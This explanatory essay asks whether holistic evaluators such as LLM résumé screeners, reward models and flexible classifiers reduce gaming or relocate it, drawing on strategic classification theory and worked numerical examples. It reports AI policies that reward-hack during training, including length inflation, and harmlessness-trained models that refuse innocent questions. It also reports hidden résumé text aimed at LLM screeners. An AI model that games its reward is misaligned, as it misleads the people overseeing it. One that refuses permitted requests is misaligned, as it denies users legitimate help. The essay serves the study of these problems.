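# Do more holistic evaluators reduce gaming or move it elsewhere?

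## What a holistic evaluator is and how gaming is measured

An evaluator is any person, formula or model that gives a score that affects whether the scored party gets something it wants, such as a loan, a high place in search results or an interview. People and organisations therefore change what the evaluator sees. Some changes make a borrower safer or a web page more useful. Others, called gaming, raise the score and little else. A common remedy for gaming is a holistic evaluator, which uses many signals and weighs them in context instead of applying a few fixed tests. This may reduce the total amount of gaming or only move it to features that are harder to see.

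Suppose a company filters résumés by keyword. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) describes the usual rule, in which software extracts the required terms from the job description, counts how many appear in the résumé, and passes the candidate if the count reaches a threshold. Applicants who learn of the rule copy the terms into their résumés. The question is what applicants do after the company replaces the filter with a large language model (LLM) that reads the whole résumé.

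Some applicants will find that stuffing a résumé with keywords no longer works. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) asked consumer AI systems to rate a service-industry résumé stuffed with misused finance terms for a finance director's job. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini rated it as low as a plain service-industry résumé. The fast version of Grok gave it 92 out of 100, against 15 for the plain one, so a model that takes in the whole text may still, in effect, be counting keywords. Applicants may also find a new trick, which is to produce the résumé with the same LLM that screens it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring pipelines and found that candidates whose résumés came from the screening LLM were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who submitted human-written ones.

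Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés for text that software can extract but a human reader cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. About 1% contained some, and over 90% of those cases were hidden skills or experience, not commands to the model. In the dataset with the longer history, the share of résumés with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Counting this one trick does not show whether gaming has declined overall, because the fall might equally mean that applicants game less or that they have moved to something a detector of hidden text cannot find.

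### Six changes that go by one name

"More holistic" can mean at least six different changes, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect gaming in the same way.

An evaluator may use more signals. A lender that considers rent payments as well as the repayment record gives applicants more to fake, but also more chances to find something easy to fake. An evaluator may instead combine the same signals more flexibly, for instance by giving long experience less weight when the skills are out of date. This makes the score harder for outsiders to predict, but a flexible rule can also have unusual cases where a small change raises the score a lot.

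An evaluator that reads in context values a word according to the text around it. A simple version turns the résumé and the job description into vectors and compares their directions, so a synonym can count as well as the exact term. A language model can go further and consider how a term is used. Webster's stuffed résumé, for example, mentioned overhearing conversations about working capital, and a competent reader gives no credit for that. Some evaluators also reason before scoring, writing out an assessment and deriving the score from it. This may reveal contradictions, but a persuasive text may also steer the assessment.

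Holistic evaluators often keep their rules secret and revise them frequently, but neither practice gives them more information about what they evaluate. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, doubt that secrecy lasts, since information leaks and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. Revision makes tricks stop working sooner, but it can also devalue honest investments that people made under the old rule. Theorists study repeated revision as performative prediction, which *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes as a setting where the classifier and the people it classifies interact repeatedly and the population may shift over time.

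A company that replaces a keyword filter with an LLM typically makes several of these changes at once, so a drop in gaming alone does not show which change caused it.

### Gaming, improvement and relocation

Gaming means changing what the evaluator sees so that the score rises without a matching rise in the quality it should measure. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so an admissions formula might use it, and parents could then fill an attic with unread books. Goodhart's law is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in a 1975 article on British monetary policy and later restated it (Goodhart 2006).

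Improvement is a change made to win a higher score that also raises the quality being measured. The difference between improvement and gaming is causal. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a software company that gives applicants credit for open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, an applicant who contributes more to get hired has improved, but if contributions only reflect skill, the applicant has gamed the hiring rule. Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule brings about as average true quality after people respond to it, minus average true quality before.

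An evaluator's list of features is not enough to tell whether it will produce gaming or real improvement. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the score depends only on a consequence of skill, yet applicants become more skilled because raising the consequence together with one of its causes is easier than raising the consequence alone. A feature's manipulation cost, meaning how hard it is for the scored party to shift that feature by a given amount, therefore matters as much as the feature itself. People and systems also differ in gaming ability, which is how easily they can shift features, apart from their true quality.

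Most real responses mix gaming with improvement. An applicant who takes a short course may learn a little but raise their score a lot. The early models of strategic classification excluded such cases because they assumed that changing features never changed quality. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops that assumption and lets manipulation and improvement coexist, with the line between them depending on the rule in use. The word "matching" in the definition of gaming also allows for mixtures, since only the part of the score gain that isn't matched by a gain in quality counts as gaming.

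Relocation means that total gaming persists after the evaluator changes but shifts to different features. For example, applicants stop adding keywords and start paying for fluent prose.

### When the scored party is an AI model

AI developers face the same problem in training. They call the AI model being trained a policy, meaning a rule that turns prompts into responses. Training shifts the policy towards responses that score well, much as applicants shift their résumés towards whatever gets interviews.

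A reward model produces the scores used to train a policy. Developers commonly train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, so that it gives the marked response the higher score.

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score or compare pieces of work. When used in training, it acts as a reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy's target is then only another model's approximation of human values.

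A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a grader checks one by one and adds up into a score. A rubric for résumés could include criteria that *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) draws from Japanese careers advice, such as giving achievements in concrete numbers, focusing on a single selling point, and keeping a consistent style.

A proxy score is the score that the party being evaluated, such as a policy or a job applicant, is trying to raise. Gaming by a policy in training is called reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

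### The gap and what carries it

The test for gaming has two steps. Write P for the average proxy score and Q for average true quality, on a common scale, with 0 for the time before people have an incentive to respond and 1 for the time after. The gap is

G = (P₁ − P₀) − (Q₁ − Q₀).

Comparing the gap G under the old and new evaluators, and identifying which features account for it each time, shows whether gaming has fallen or moved. The new evaluator has reduced gaming if the gap has shrunk. If the gap is the same size but different features account for it, gaming has moved.

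Suppose the company with the keyword filter could measure quality with a paid work trial, and that scores and quality both averaged 50 out of 100 before applicants learned how the screening worked. The invented numbers below show what happens under the keyword filter and three possible outcomes under its replacement.

| Evaluator | Score gain | Quality gain | Gap | Carried by keywords | Carried by phrasing | Carried by invented experience |
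|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 20 | 2 | 18 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| LLM, outcome A | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| LLM, outcome B | 20 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| LLM, outcome C | 12 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

In every outcome the new evaluator removes 15 points of keyword gaming, so an auditor who looked only at keywords would report the same success three times. But 3 of those points come back through other features in outcome A, all 15 in outcome B, and 7 in outcome C. Outcome C is part reduction and part relocation, and real cases will probably often look like that. A large score gain does not by itself show gaming. If quality had risen by 14 points in outcome B, the gap would have been 6.

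An average also doesn't show who benefits. If every applicant gains the same 18 points, the ranking doesn't change and the harm is wasted effort. But if some applicants are better at gaming than others, they displace stronger candidates, so the spread of the gap matters as well as its size.

Measures similar to G already appear in research on AI training. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" for a single response as true reward minus proxy reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward as training proceeds. Because the two rewards have different units, it multiplies the true gain by a constant fitted on the first tenth of training, when it assumes the two move together. The constant would absorb any gaming in that period, so the measure would miss it.

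A growing gap does not imply falling quality. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of extreme selection on a proxy depends on whether very large errors in the proxy are rarer than very large values of the true goal. If they are, harder optimisation stays useful. As such errors become more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

For the second step, the simplest method is to undo one change at a time and score the result again, though the separate effects will not add up exactly to the total if features interact. Another method compares items that are alike in the suspect feature. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sorted responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and measured how much the reward rose within buckets. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, the reward rose by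 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length, so length accounted for nearly all of the gain. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, more than half of the gain remained after the same comparison. These figures divide up the gain in proxy score, not the gap, since a longer answer is sometimes more informative. Length is still a problem in recent work. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training of the model Qwen3-8B doubled its average response on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

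### Why accuracy on old data does not answer the question

Vendors and researchers usually compare evaluators by accuracy on past cases. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) does this carefully for keyword and semantic screening. It generates 1,000 résumé–job pairs and labels candidates as qualified if they have at least 80% of the required skills, then describes those skills using randomly chosen synonyms and acronyms. This fairly tests whether a filter can handle varied vocabulary, but it cannot measure gaming because the simulated candidates don't adapt their résumés to get the job.

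In the example of the books in the attic, the number of books predicts success well on old data, and a formula that uses it scores well, because no parent has yet had a reason to buy books for the sake of the score. Old data therefore can't be used to measure the gap or what makes it up.

Results on reward models suggest that an evaluator's measured accuracy is only a weak guide to the quality of a policy trained on it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error limits how badly the resulting policy can do. They also proved that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which the policy can still turn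 out badly, mainly because optimisation moves it away from the data used to measure the error.

### Standing in for true quality

Calculating the gap requires a measure of true quality, which is usually missing. An employer, for example, never sees the work of the applicants it turned away. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that in AI training, developers mostly use reward models because they do not know the true reward function. The usual training curves do not help. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that the reward keeps rising and the policy stays within its permitted distance from the starting model while quality declines, and that only a separate evaluation reveals the decline.

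Such an evaluation yields a reference score from a stronger or independent evaluator that nobody optimised against. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded those refusals, while a held-out reward model penalised them. This conflict did not arise on a dataset of prompts that were actually harmful, so the size of the gap also depends on the choice of test cases.

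A reference score can share the proxy's blind spots. Singhal and colleagues trained one policy only to reach a target length. Simulated human judges preferred its WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with a learned reward model. Singhal and colleagues lean towards the view that the longer answers were better. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text but won only 48% of the time, so they suspect that training for length also made the answers more descriptive. However, they warn that the simulated judges may favour longer answers.

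Blind spots shared by an evaluator and its reference make the measured gap too small, and this affects some evaluators more than others. An LLM used as the reference will easily detect the keyword stuffing that gets past a keyword filter. But if the same LLM is used to check another LLM, both may reward the same fluent phrasing, and outcome B in the table would then look like outcome A. Such comparisons therefore tend to make the holistic evaluator look better than it is, unless the reference is based on something else, such as work trials, repayment records or human experts with time to check.

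## Why gaming moves to whatever is cheapest to change

Measuring the gap shows how much people game an evaluator and which features they use to do it. Predicting this requires a model of how people respond to a score. Economists and computer scientists often use the same simple model, in which the score is a weighted sum of features and the effort needed to change a feature grows with the square of the change.

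Take a company that scores applicants this way. Each feature has a weight w and a natural level, which is the value it would have if nothing depended on the score. An applicant can shift the feature by an amount d at a cost of ½cd², where c is the feature's manipulation cost. Squaring d makes each further step dearer than the last: a few extra keywords slip easily into a résumé, but the fiftieth takes some contriving. Assume that a point of score is worth one unit of cost to the applicant, and that the shift does nothing for quality, so it is pure gaming. The applicant's net gain is wd − ½cd². It pays to go on shifting until the value of a little more, w, equals its cost, cd, which gives

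d = w/c.

Each unit of shift adds w points, so the feature inflates the score by

w × w/c = w²/c.

A feature's inflation grows with the square of its weight, because a heavier weight makes each unit of shift worth more and also leads the applicant to shift more. Halving the weight therefore cuts the inflation to a quarter. The applicant puts ½w²/c into the shift, which is half of what the extra points are worth.

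### Adding a second feature

If the company scores only keywords, with weight 1 and cost 1, gaming raises every applicant's score by 1. Suppose it then splits the weight equally between keywords and a work sample that also has cost 1. Gaming now adds 0.5² ÷ 1 = 0.25 through each feature, for a total of 0.5, half the original amount. Ten such features with equal weights would cut it to a tenth.

Suppose the company adds fluent prose instead of the work sample. Fluency has a cost of only 0.1 because applicants can have an LLM polish their text. Keywords still add 0.25 to inflation, but fluency adds 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5. Total inflation is 2.75, nearly three times what it was under keywords alone, and about 91% of it comes from fluency.

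The outcome depends on how much weight the feature that is easiest to change gets. The weights below always sum to 1, so the score stays on the same scale.

| Weight on keywords | Weight on fluency | Inflation from keywords | Inflation from fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 |

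Adding fluency reduces gaming slightly if its weight is below about 0.18, even though fluency is easy to fake. Total gaming is lowest when each feature's weight is proportional to how hard it is to fake. But companies usually choose weights that predict quality on past cases, and they can't learn from ungamed data how hard each feature is to fake. If keywords and fluency predicted job performance equally well before anyone gamed them, a standard fit would weight them equally, which gives the result in the bottom row.

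Gaming moves even more abruptly if costs are proportional to the shift and each person has a fixed budget. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) uses this version. A unit of budget spent on a feature adds w/c points, so each person puts everything into the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost. With equal weights of 0.5, the ratio is 0.5 for keywords and 5 for fluency. An applicant with a budget of 1 shifts fluency by 10 and gains 5 points, compared with 1 point under the keyword filter. If the company has lowered the weight on fluency to just above 1/11, a tiny further cut to below 1/11 makes every applicant switch entirely back to keywords.

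Which version fits better probably depends on the type of gaming. Things sold at a fixed price, such as paid reviews, seem to fit proportional costs. Exaggeration seems closer to squared costs, because the risk of discovery grows with the size of the lie.

### Unequal gaming ability

If every applicant gains the same 2.75 points, the ranking stays the same and the company can recover the old scores by subtracting 2.75. Ball (2019) proves the general result in *Scoring Strategic Agents* that when everyone is equally able to distort the features, whoever uses them can work out the distortion and subtract it without losing information. The wasted effort comes to 1.375 per applicant.

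If half the applicants instead have a cost of 1 and the other half a cost of 10, and the company goes back to scoring keywords alone, inflation is 1 point for the low-cost half and 0.1 for the high-cost half. An applicant with a natural score of 2.5 and a cost of 10 ends up with 2.6, behind someone with a natural score of 2 and a cost of 1, who ends up with 3. The same reversal happens whenever the better applicant has the higher cost and leads by less than 0.9. The company can subtract the average inflation of 0.55, but it cannot see who belongs to which half, so it still overrates the low-cost applicants by 0.45 and underrates the others by 0.45.

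If the same people are good at gaming every feature, adding features changes this error in the same proportion as total inflation. Adding the work sample cuts the error from 0.45 to 0.225, but adding fluency instead, which is a tenth as hard to change, raises it to about 1.24. If skill at padding keywords is unrelated to skill at dressing up work samples, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error with two features that are equally hard to change is only about 0.16. In Ball's model, no information is lost if everyone's total inflation is the same, even when people differ on each feature, as they would if the best keyword padders were the worst at everything else. This cancellation is a good reason to use many signals, but a weaker one if a single tool or paid adviser can improve all of them together.

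*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies what an observer can learn when people differ in both their natural level of a feature and their ability to game it. The observer sees only the resulting value, which may be high for either reason. As the stakes rise, or as the feature becomes easier to manipulate, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural levels. Showing the same data to more observers can therefore make the data less informative to existing users. If employers began to read credit records, for example, borrowers would have more reason to manipulate those records, and lenders could learn less from them.

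### Giving manipulable data less weight

An evaluator that expects gaming can rely less on the data. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik work out how much less. In their model, the evaluator multiplies one observed feature by a weight and adds a constant, aiming to match each person's natural level as closely as possible. In their main example, natural levels and gaming ability have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

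Before anyone games the feature, the best weight is 1. Once people respond to that weight, a regression on the new data gives 0.5. At this lower weight people game less, so the feature becomes more informative and the next regression gives 0.8. With continued refitting, the weight settles at about 0.68, a fixed point where it is the best weight for the data it produces.

Yet the fixed-point weight of 0.68 is still too high for an evaluator that can commit to a weight in advance, which does best at about 0.59. By their formula, with the constant corrected for average inflation, the mean squared error is 1 at a weight of 1, no better than ignoring the feature. It falls to about 0.32 at the fixed point and 0.29 at the best weight. Going below the fixed point helps because the fit there is already as good as it can be, so a small cut in the weight barely worsens it, while the reduction in gaming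 immediately makes the feature more informative.

Keeping to the lower weight takes discipline. Data gathered under a weight of 0.59 would support a weight of about 0.74, so an analyst who looked only at the latest figures would always recommend raising it. Frankel and Kartik also note that competition pushes towards the fixed point, because a bank that deliberately underused credit data would put itself at a disadvantage. Their advice assumes that the evaluator doesn't care about gaming ability. A college may care about a student's ability to study for a test as well as about aptitude, and if it cares enough about that ability, it may do better to raise the weight.

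Ball extends the analysis to several features. When the errors in different features are unrelated, the best linear score gives every feature some positive weight, with more weight on features that track quality closely and that people are about equally able to distort. The score's accuracy depends much more on how widely gaming ability varies than on its average level. If every applicant polished their prose with the same LLM to the same degree, fluency would be easy to fake, but the company could subtract the effect. Fluency becomes a less accurate signal when only some applicants do this.

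Ball also compares three arrangements. In the first, a lender sees all of a borrower's features and interprets them as well as it can. In the second, it sees only a score from an intermediary such as the credit-scoring company FICO. In the third, it commits in advance to a rule for using the features. Distortion reduces accuracy most in the first arrangement and least in the third. A lender that sees every feature gives each one the weight that the current data justify, and borrowers respond to those weights. If it sees only the score, it cannot undo the intermediary's decision to discount a feature. A holistic evaluator that reads everything and judges each case on its merits is therefore in the least protected of the three positions, unless it also commits in advance to discounting features that some people can easily fake.

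### Retraining in a simulation

Many organisations refit their rule when it stops working instead of trying to anticipate gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated this with 10,000 people and three behaviours, A, B and C. In the true relationship, A has a weight of 3 and the others 0.1 each. A is also the cheapest to change. Changing A, B and C costs 1, 2 and 4 respectively for a random half of the people, and a tenth as much for the other half. Changing a behaviour does not alter the decision a person ought to receive.

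| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Squared loss on training data | Squared loss once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to ungamed data | 3.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Anticipates gaming | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The formula w²/c explains the huge losses. Under the original rule, A inflates the score by about 9 points for people with high costs and about 91 for people with low costs, and the average of the squares is a little over 4,000. Retraining removes the weight on A and cuts inflation by about 40%, to about 5 and 54 points, but nearly all of the remaining inflation comes from B and C. C has a negative weight, so people gain by suppressing it. This is outcome C in the earlier résumé table, where gaming is partly reduced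 and partly relocated.

The rule then swings back. Once A has no weight, nobody games it, so it looks like an excellent predictor again in the next batch of data. After a thousand rounds, the process still alternated between two bad rules, with losses of about 8,401 and 1,101. Each rule had looked good on the data used to fit it, so every one would have passed the usual accuracy check.

The weights for the rule in the last row were chosen by calculating how people would respond to each candidate rule. This rule reduces inflation to about 2% of the original level and subtracts the average of what remains, but it does so by putting almost no weight on the most informative behaviour. Under the simulation's parameters, giving everyone the same average decision would produce a loss of about 10, so a loss of 6.86 means that the rule captures only about 30% of what there was to predict. When the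 best signal is also the easiest to fake, preventing gaming means losing a lot of information.

Björkegren and colleagues say that they chose the parameters to illustrate a case where manipulation has a large effect, and they assume the rule's designer knows exactly how the difficulty of gaming varies across people. The endless swinging also depends on refitting each rule to the latest round alone. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2018), an earlier version of the work, used different parameters and refitted to the data from all previous rounds. The loss fell from about 3,961 to 626 after one retraining and to 8.4 after two, against 1.9 for the rule that anticipated gaming. So retraining on all previous rounds can remove most of the loss, though in that version the people with more of behaviour A were also better at gaming, which made gaming itself a useful signal. Björkegren and colleagues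 later tested rules that anticipate gaming in a field experiment in Kenya, where they had to estimate how difficult gaming was.

Simplifying the rule is no substitute. LASSO, a common method for doing this, penalises large weights and drops weak predictors. In another simulation from the 2025 paper, one of two behaviours predicted slightly better but was eight times easier to change. LASSO dropped the harder-to-change behaviour first, leaving a rule based only on the one people could more easily fake.

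### Work that the score leaves out

In the models above, gaming makes the evaluation less accurate but does not take time away from useful work. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered the case where it does. Their employee divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus for the measured tasks draws attention away from the rest. For instance, a teacher whose pay depends on test results may drill pupils for the test and spend less time on curiosity or clear writing.

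This result depends on the tasks competing for the employee's attention and on the employee being willing to do a reasonable amount of work even without a bonus. If the employer also cannot do without the unmeasured task, the best contract may be a fixed salary with no bonus, even when another task is easy to measure. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards for competing tasks should be.

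This gives a reason for holistic evaluation that the formula for inflation leaves out. A school that can judge a teacher's effect on pupils' writing as well as on their test results can reward both, so the teacher has less reason to neglect either. But the new measure has to respond to the neglected work. If teachers can raise it with less effort by staging a good lesson on inspection day, the school has added staging lessons as another task and is rewarding it.

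### When a score draws out improvement

People can often raise a score by gaming or by improving, and they tend to choose whichever takes less effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can make improving more attractive than gaming. In their model, a person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among activities. Each activity raises one or more features, and the evaluator sees the features but not the activities.

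Their example is a course with a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, or can cheat on the test or look up the homework answers online, each of which raises only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of study raises each mark by 3, an hour of cheating raises the test mark by 5, and an hour of looking up answers raises the homework mark by 5. If the grade depends only on the test, the student gains most by cheating. If it depends only on homework, the student gains most by looking up the answers. But if each counts for half, an hour of study adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds only 2.5, so the student studies. Any weight on the test between 40% and 60% has the same effect.

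Here the richer evaluator works better than either of its parts. Gaming is the easier way to raise either mark alone, but studying is the better choice when both count because it raises both at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the same point about restaurants on a review site. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both good reviews and visitors, so a ranking that balances the two encourages owners to improve the food.

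The effect disappears if the tricks take little enough effort. Suppose an hour of either trick now adds 7. Half an hour of each raises both marks by 3.5, while an hour of study raises them by 3, so no choice of weights can make study the better use of the hour. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can induce a given pattern of effort unless the person could get better features by moving effort from the wanted activities to unwanted ones. They also prove that if any rule that never penalises better features can induce the pattern, then a linear rule can. In this model, at least, a more complicated formula cannot help an evaluator whose features are all easier to fake than to earn, and the evaluator has to use a different feature or make faking harder.

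The test is hard to apply in practice because the teacher must know how far an hour of each activity raises each mark, and must have thought of every activity that matters. Students also differ. Someone with access to a good answer-sharing group may face the 7s while a classmate faces the 5s, so the same weights lead one to cheat and the other to study. A single service that raised both marks by 4 an hour would also defeat the scheme, even though neither original trick had become any easier.

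When responses really are improvements, the evaluator can be less exact. *PAC Learning with Improvements* gives the example of a hiring test whose pass mark is slightly too high. If applicants just below the mark can raise their skill enough to cross it, every qualified applicant can pass and everyone who passes is qualified. If the mark is too low, unqualified applicants can pass without becoming good enough. This favours strict rules, though they require extra effort from some qualified people. Real change can also be harmful. For example, an athlete who trains for strength to satisfy a selector may lose endurance, which could be what the sport requires.

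### Why telling them apart takes causal knowledge

All of this assumes the evaluator knows which changes raise quality. Bechavod and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a university that finds two good predictors of success among its applicants: their school grades and the make of car their parents drive to the visit day. Suppose doing well at school helps students succeed at university, while the car only reflects other advantages. Past records may show equally strong correlations for both, so the university cannot tell from those records which one to reward.

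Miller, Milli and Hardt gave a formal proof of this difficulty. As Bechavod and colleagues summarise the result, designing incentives that make people improve is at least as hard as causal inference, the problem of working out which variables change which others. The intuition is that a reliable method for designing such incentives would also answer causal questions. For example, someone could find out whether grades affect later success by using the method to check whether rewarding better grades would produce more successful students. Adding more signals does not avoid the problem, and may enlarge it, since the designer must also work out whether changing each new signal changes anything else.

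Experiments can supply the missing knowledge, and Bechavod and colleagues show that people's responses to a score can serve as experiments. When the university puts weight on cars, more applicants arrive in expensive ones but do no better in their studies. The correlation between cars and academic success weakens, so the next refit reduces the weight. Grades keep their weight because students who study more to raise them also do better later. Bechavod and colleagues prove that periodic refitting can recover the true effect of every feature, given enough people and a suitable rule for choosing between equally good fits.

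Refitting works in the university example but fails in the simulation with behaviours A, B and C because responses have different effects in the two models. In the university example, applicants actually change their features, the changes affect results in a stable way, and the university eventually observes those results and keeps all its past data. In the simulation, the changes never affect the right decision, even when the behaviour had been a good predictor, and each refit uses only data from the last round. Bechavod and colleagues exclude outright deception for the same reason. If students cheat in exams, grades predict later success less well even though learning the material still matters, and a university that refits its rule may conclude that grades are useless.

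## Complicated and secret scoring rules

Intuitively, a complicated rule should be harder to game than a simple one, and a secret rule harder still. If true, both ideas favour holistic evaluators, which are usually complicated and often secret. Researchers have tested these ideas in strategic classification, a game in which the evaluator only accepts or refuses, without giving a score.

The evaluator publishes its rule first. Each person then finds the easiest change that would get them accepted, and makes it if the gain is worth the effort. The evaluator applies the rule to the changed features, but a decision is accurate only if it matches whether the person's original features qualified them, because the change makes nobody more qualified.

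Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example with scores from 1 to 100. People who start at 50 or above are qualified, and raising a score by one point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. If the pass mark is 50, unqualified people at 48 and 49 raise their scores and are accepted. If it is 52, every decision is correct, because someone at 49 would need three more points, which would cost as much as acceptance is worth, so they don't try. But qualified people at 50 and 51 now have to raise their scores to be accepted, by two points and one point respectively.

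Raising the threshold also works when the score is a weighted sum of many features. The boundary between accepted and refused is then a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two features. Gaming shifts the whole boundary by the distance people are willing to move to be accepted, and a higher threshold shifts it back.

### What a curved boundary does

Suppose a company plots its applicants on graph paper, with test marks on one axis and experience on the other, and each applicant can move up to 2 squares in any direction. A flexible model picks out a few successful past employees with an unusual combination of the two and accepts everyone inside a circle of radius 1 around them. Anyone within 2 squares of the circle can get in, so in effect the radius is 3 and the area is nine times what the company intended. Shrinking the circle doesn't solve the problem, because even if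 the model accepts only the point at the centre, everyone within 2 squares can reach it.

Now suppose the model accepts nearly everyone in some part of the paper but rejects people inside a circle of radius 2, because past employees with that combination did badly. Everyone inside can move out, so the circle has no effect. If its radius were 3, people within a distance of 1 from the center would still be rejected.

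Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, work out the general case. They compare the published boundary with the effective one, which separates people who end up accepted from people who don't. Let α be the distance people can afford to move and κ the curvature of the published boundary, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best at that point. Curvature counts as positive where the accepted side is the inside of the circle and negative where the refused side is. At a typical point the effective curvature is

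κ/(1 + ακ).

A straight boundary (κ = 0) stays straight. Outward bulges of the accepted region become gentler, and their effective curvature never exceeds 1/α. Bulges of the refused region become sharper, and any part of the boundary where κ is below −1/α has no effect.

The effective rule can therefore be simpler or more complex than the published one. Two accepted regions merge if the refused strip between them is narrow enough. If that strip connected two larger refused regions, they become separate pieces. In one experiment, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld drew random polynomial boundaries of degree 1 to 10 and measured the lowest degree that fitted the effective boundary well. When people could move only a little, the degree hardly changed. When they could move further, it rose because smooth curves became sharp kinks. When they could move very far, it still rose for simple polynomials but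 fell considerably for complicated ones, because much of the original boundary disappeared.

Gaming limits what flexible rules can achieve. Neural networks can normally approximate almost any boundary, but once people move in response to a rule, some effective boundaries become impossible. For example, no network can limit acceptance to people who started inside a circle whose radius is smaller than the distance people can move. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld give an extreme example in which qualified and unqualified people alternate along a line, one unit apart. A flexible rule sorts them perfectly if nobody moves, but if people can move 10 units, no rule can get more than about 55% of decisions right. On simulated data where the two groups overlapped heavily, however, the best possible flexible rule was still much more accurate than the best straight line, although gaming reduced its accuracy.

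### How often flexible models were gamed

Theory does not settle which kind of model people can game more often in practice. In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) trained linear models and small neural networks, with no protection against gaming, on nine datasets. They then calculated how many people could turn a refusal into an acceptance and gain more than they lost by doing so.

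They used two attacks. The weaker one raises the model's raw score as far as seems worth the effort. Against a linear model, it moves everyone by the same amount, however far they are from the boundary, so some people overshoot and others fall short. The stronger one searches for the change that crosses the boundary with the least effort. The table gives the percentage of points that each attack gamed.

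| Dataset | Linear, weaker attack | Linear, stronger attack | Network, weaker attack | Network, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Customer Churn | 3.05 | 24.45 | 0.40 | 12.80 |
| Default of credit card | 1.27 | 6.02 | 1.67 | 4.70 |
| Employee | 0.00 | 0.32 | 17.29 | 15.57 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 3.83 | 24.92 | 4.97 | 20.85 |
| Houses | 1.45 | 10.76 | 1.31 | 9.54 |
| HR Analytics | 3.76 | 8.77 | 4.38 | 13.26 |
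| Mobile c36 | 34.98 | 37.64 | 0.00 | 28.75 |
| Statlog | 1.50 | 32.00 | 1.50 | 25.50 |
| Water Quality | 0.00 | 16.76 | 0.73 | 12.75 |

Under the stronger attack, the network did better on seven of the nine datasets, but the averages are close, at 16% for networks and 18% for linear models. Even this small advantage may not be real, because the stronger attack reliably finds the best move against a linear model but can get stuck against a network on a move that is only better than similar ones. The linear figures should therefore be nearly complete, while the network figures are minimums. On the Employee data, the weaker attack found more openings in the network than the stronger one did, so the stronger one certainly misses some. The counts also leave out people whom the model already accepted, which favours models that accept more people.

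An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests the opposite. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) tested attacks on Give Me Some Credit, a set of loan records. The stronger attack gamed 49% of data points against a linear model and 61% against a neural network. On this evidence, flexible models are not reliably harder to game.

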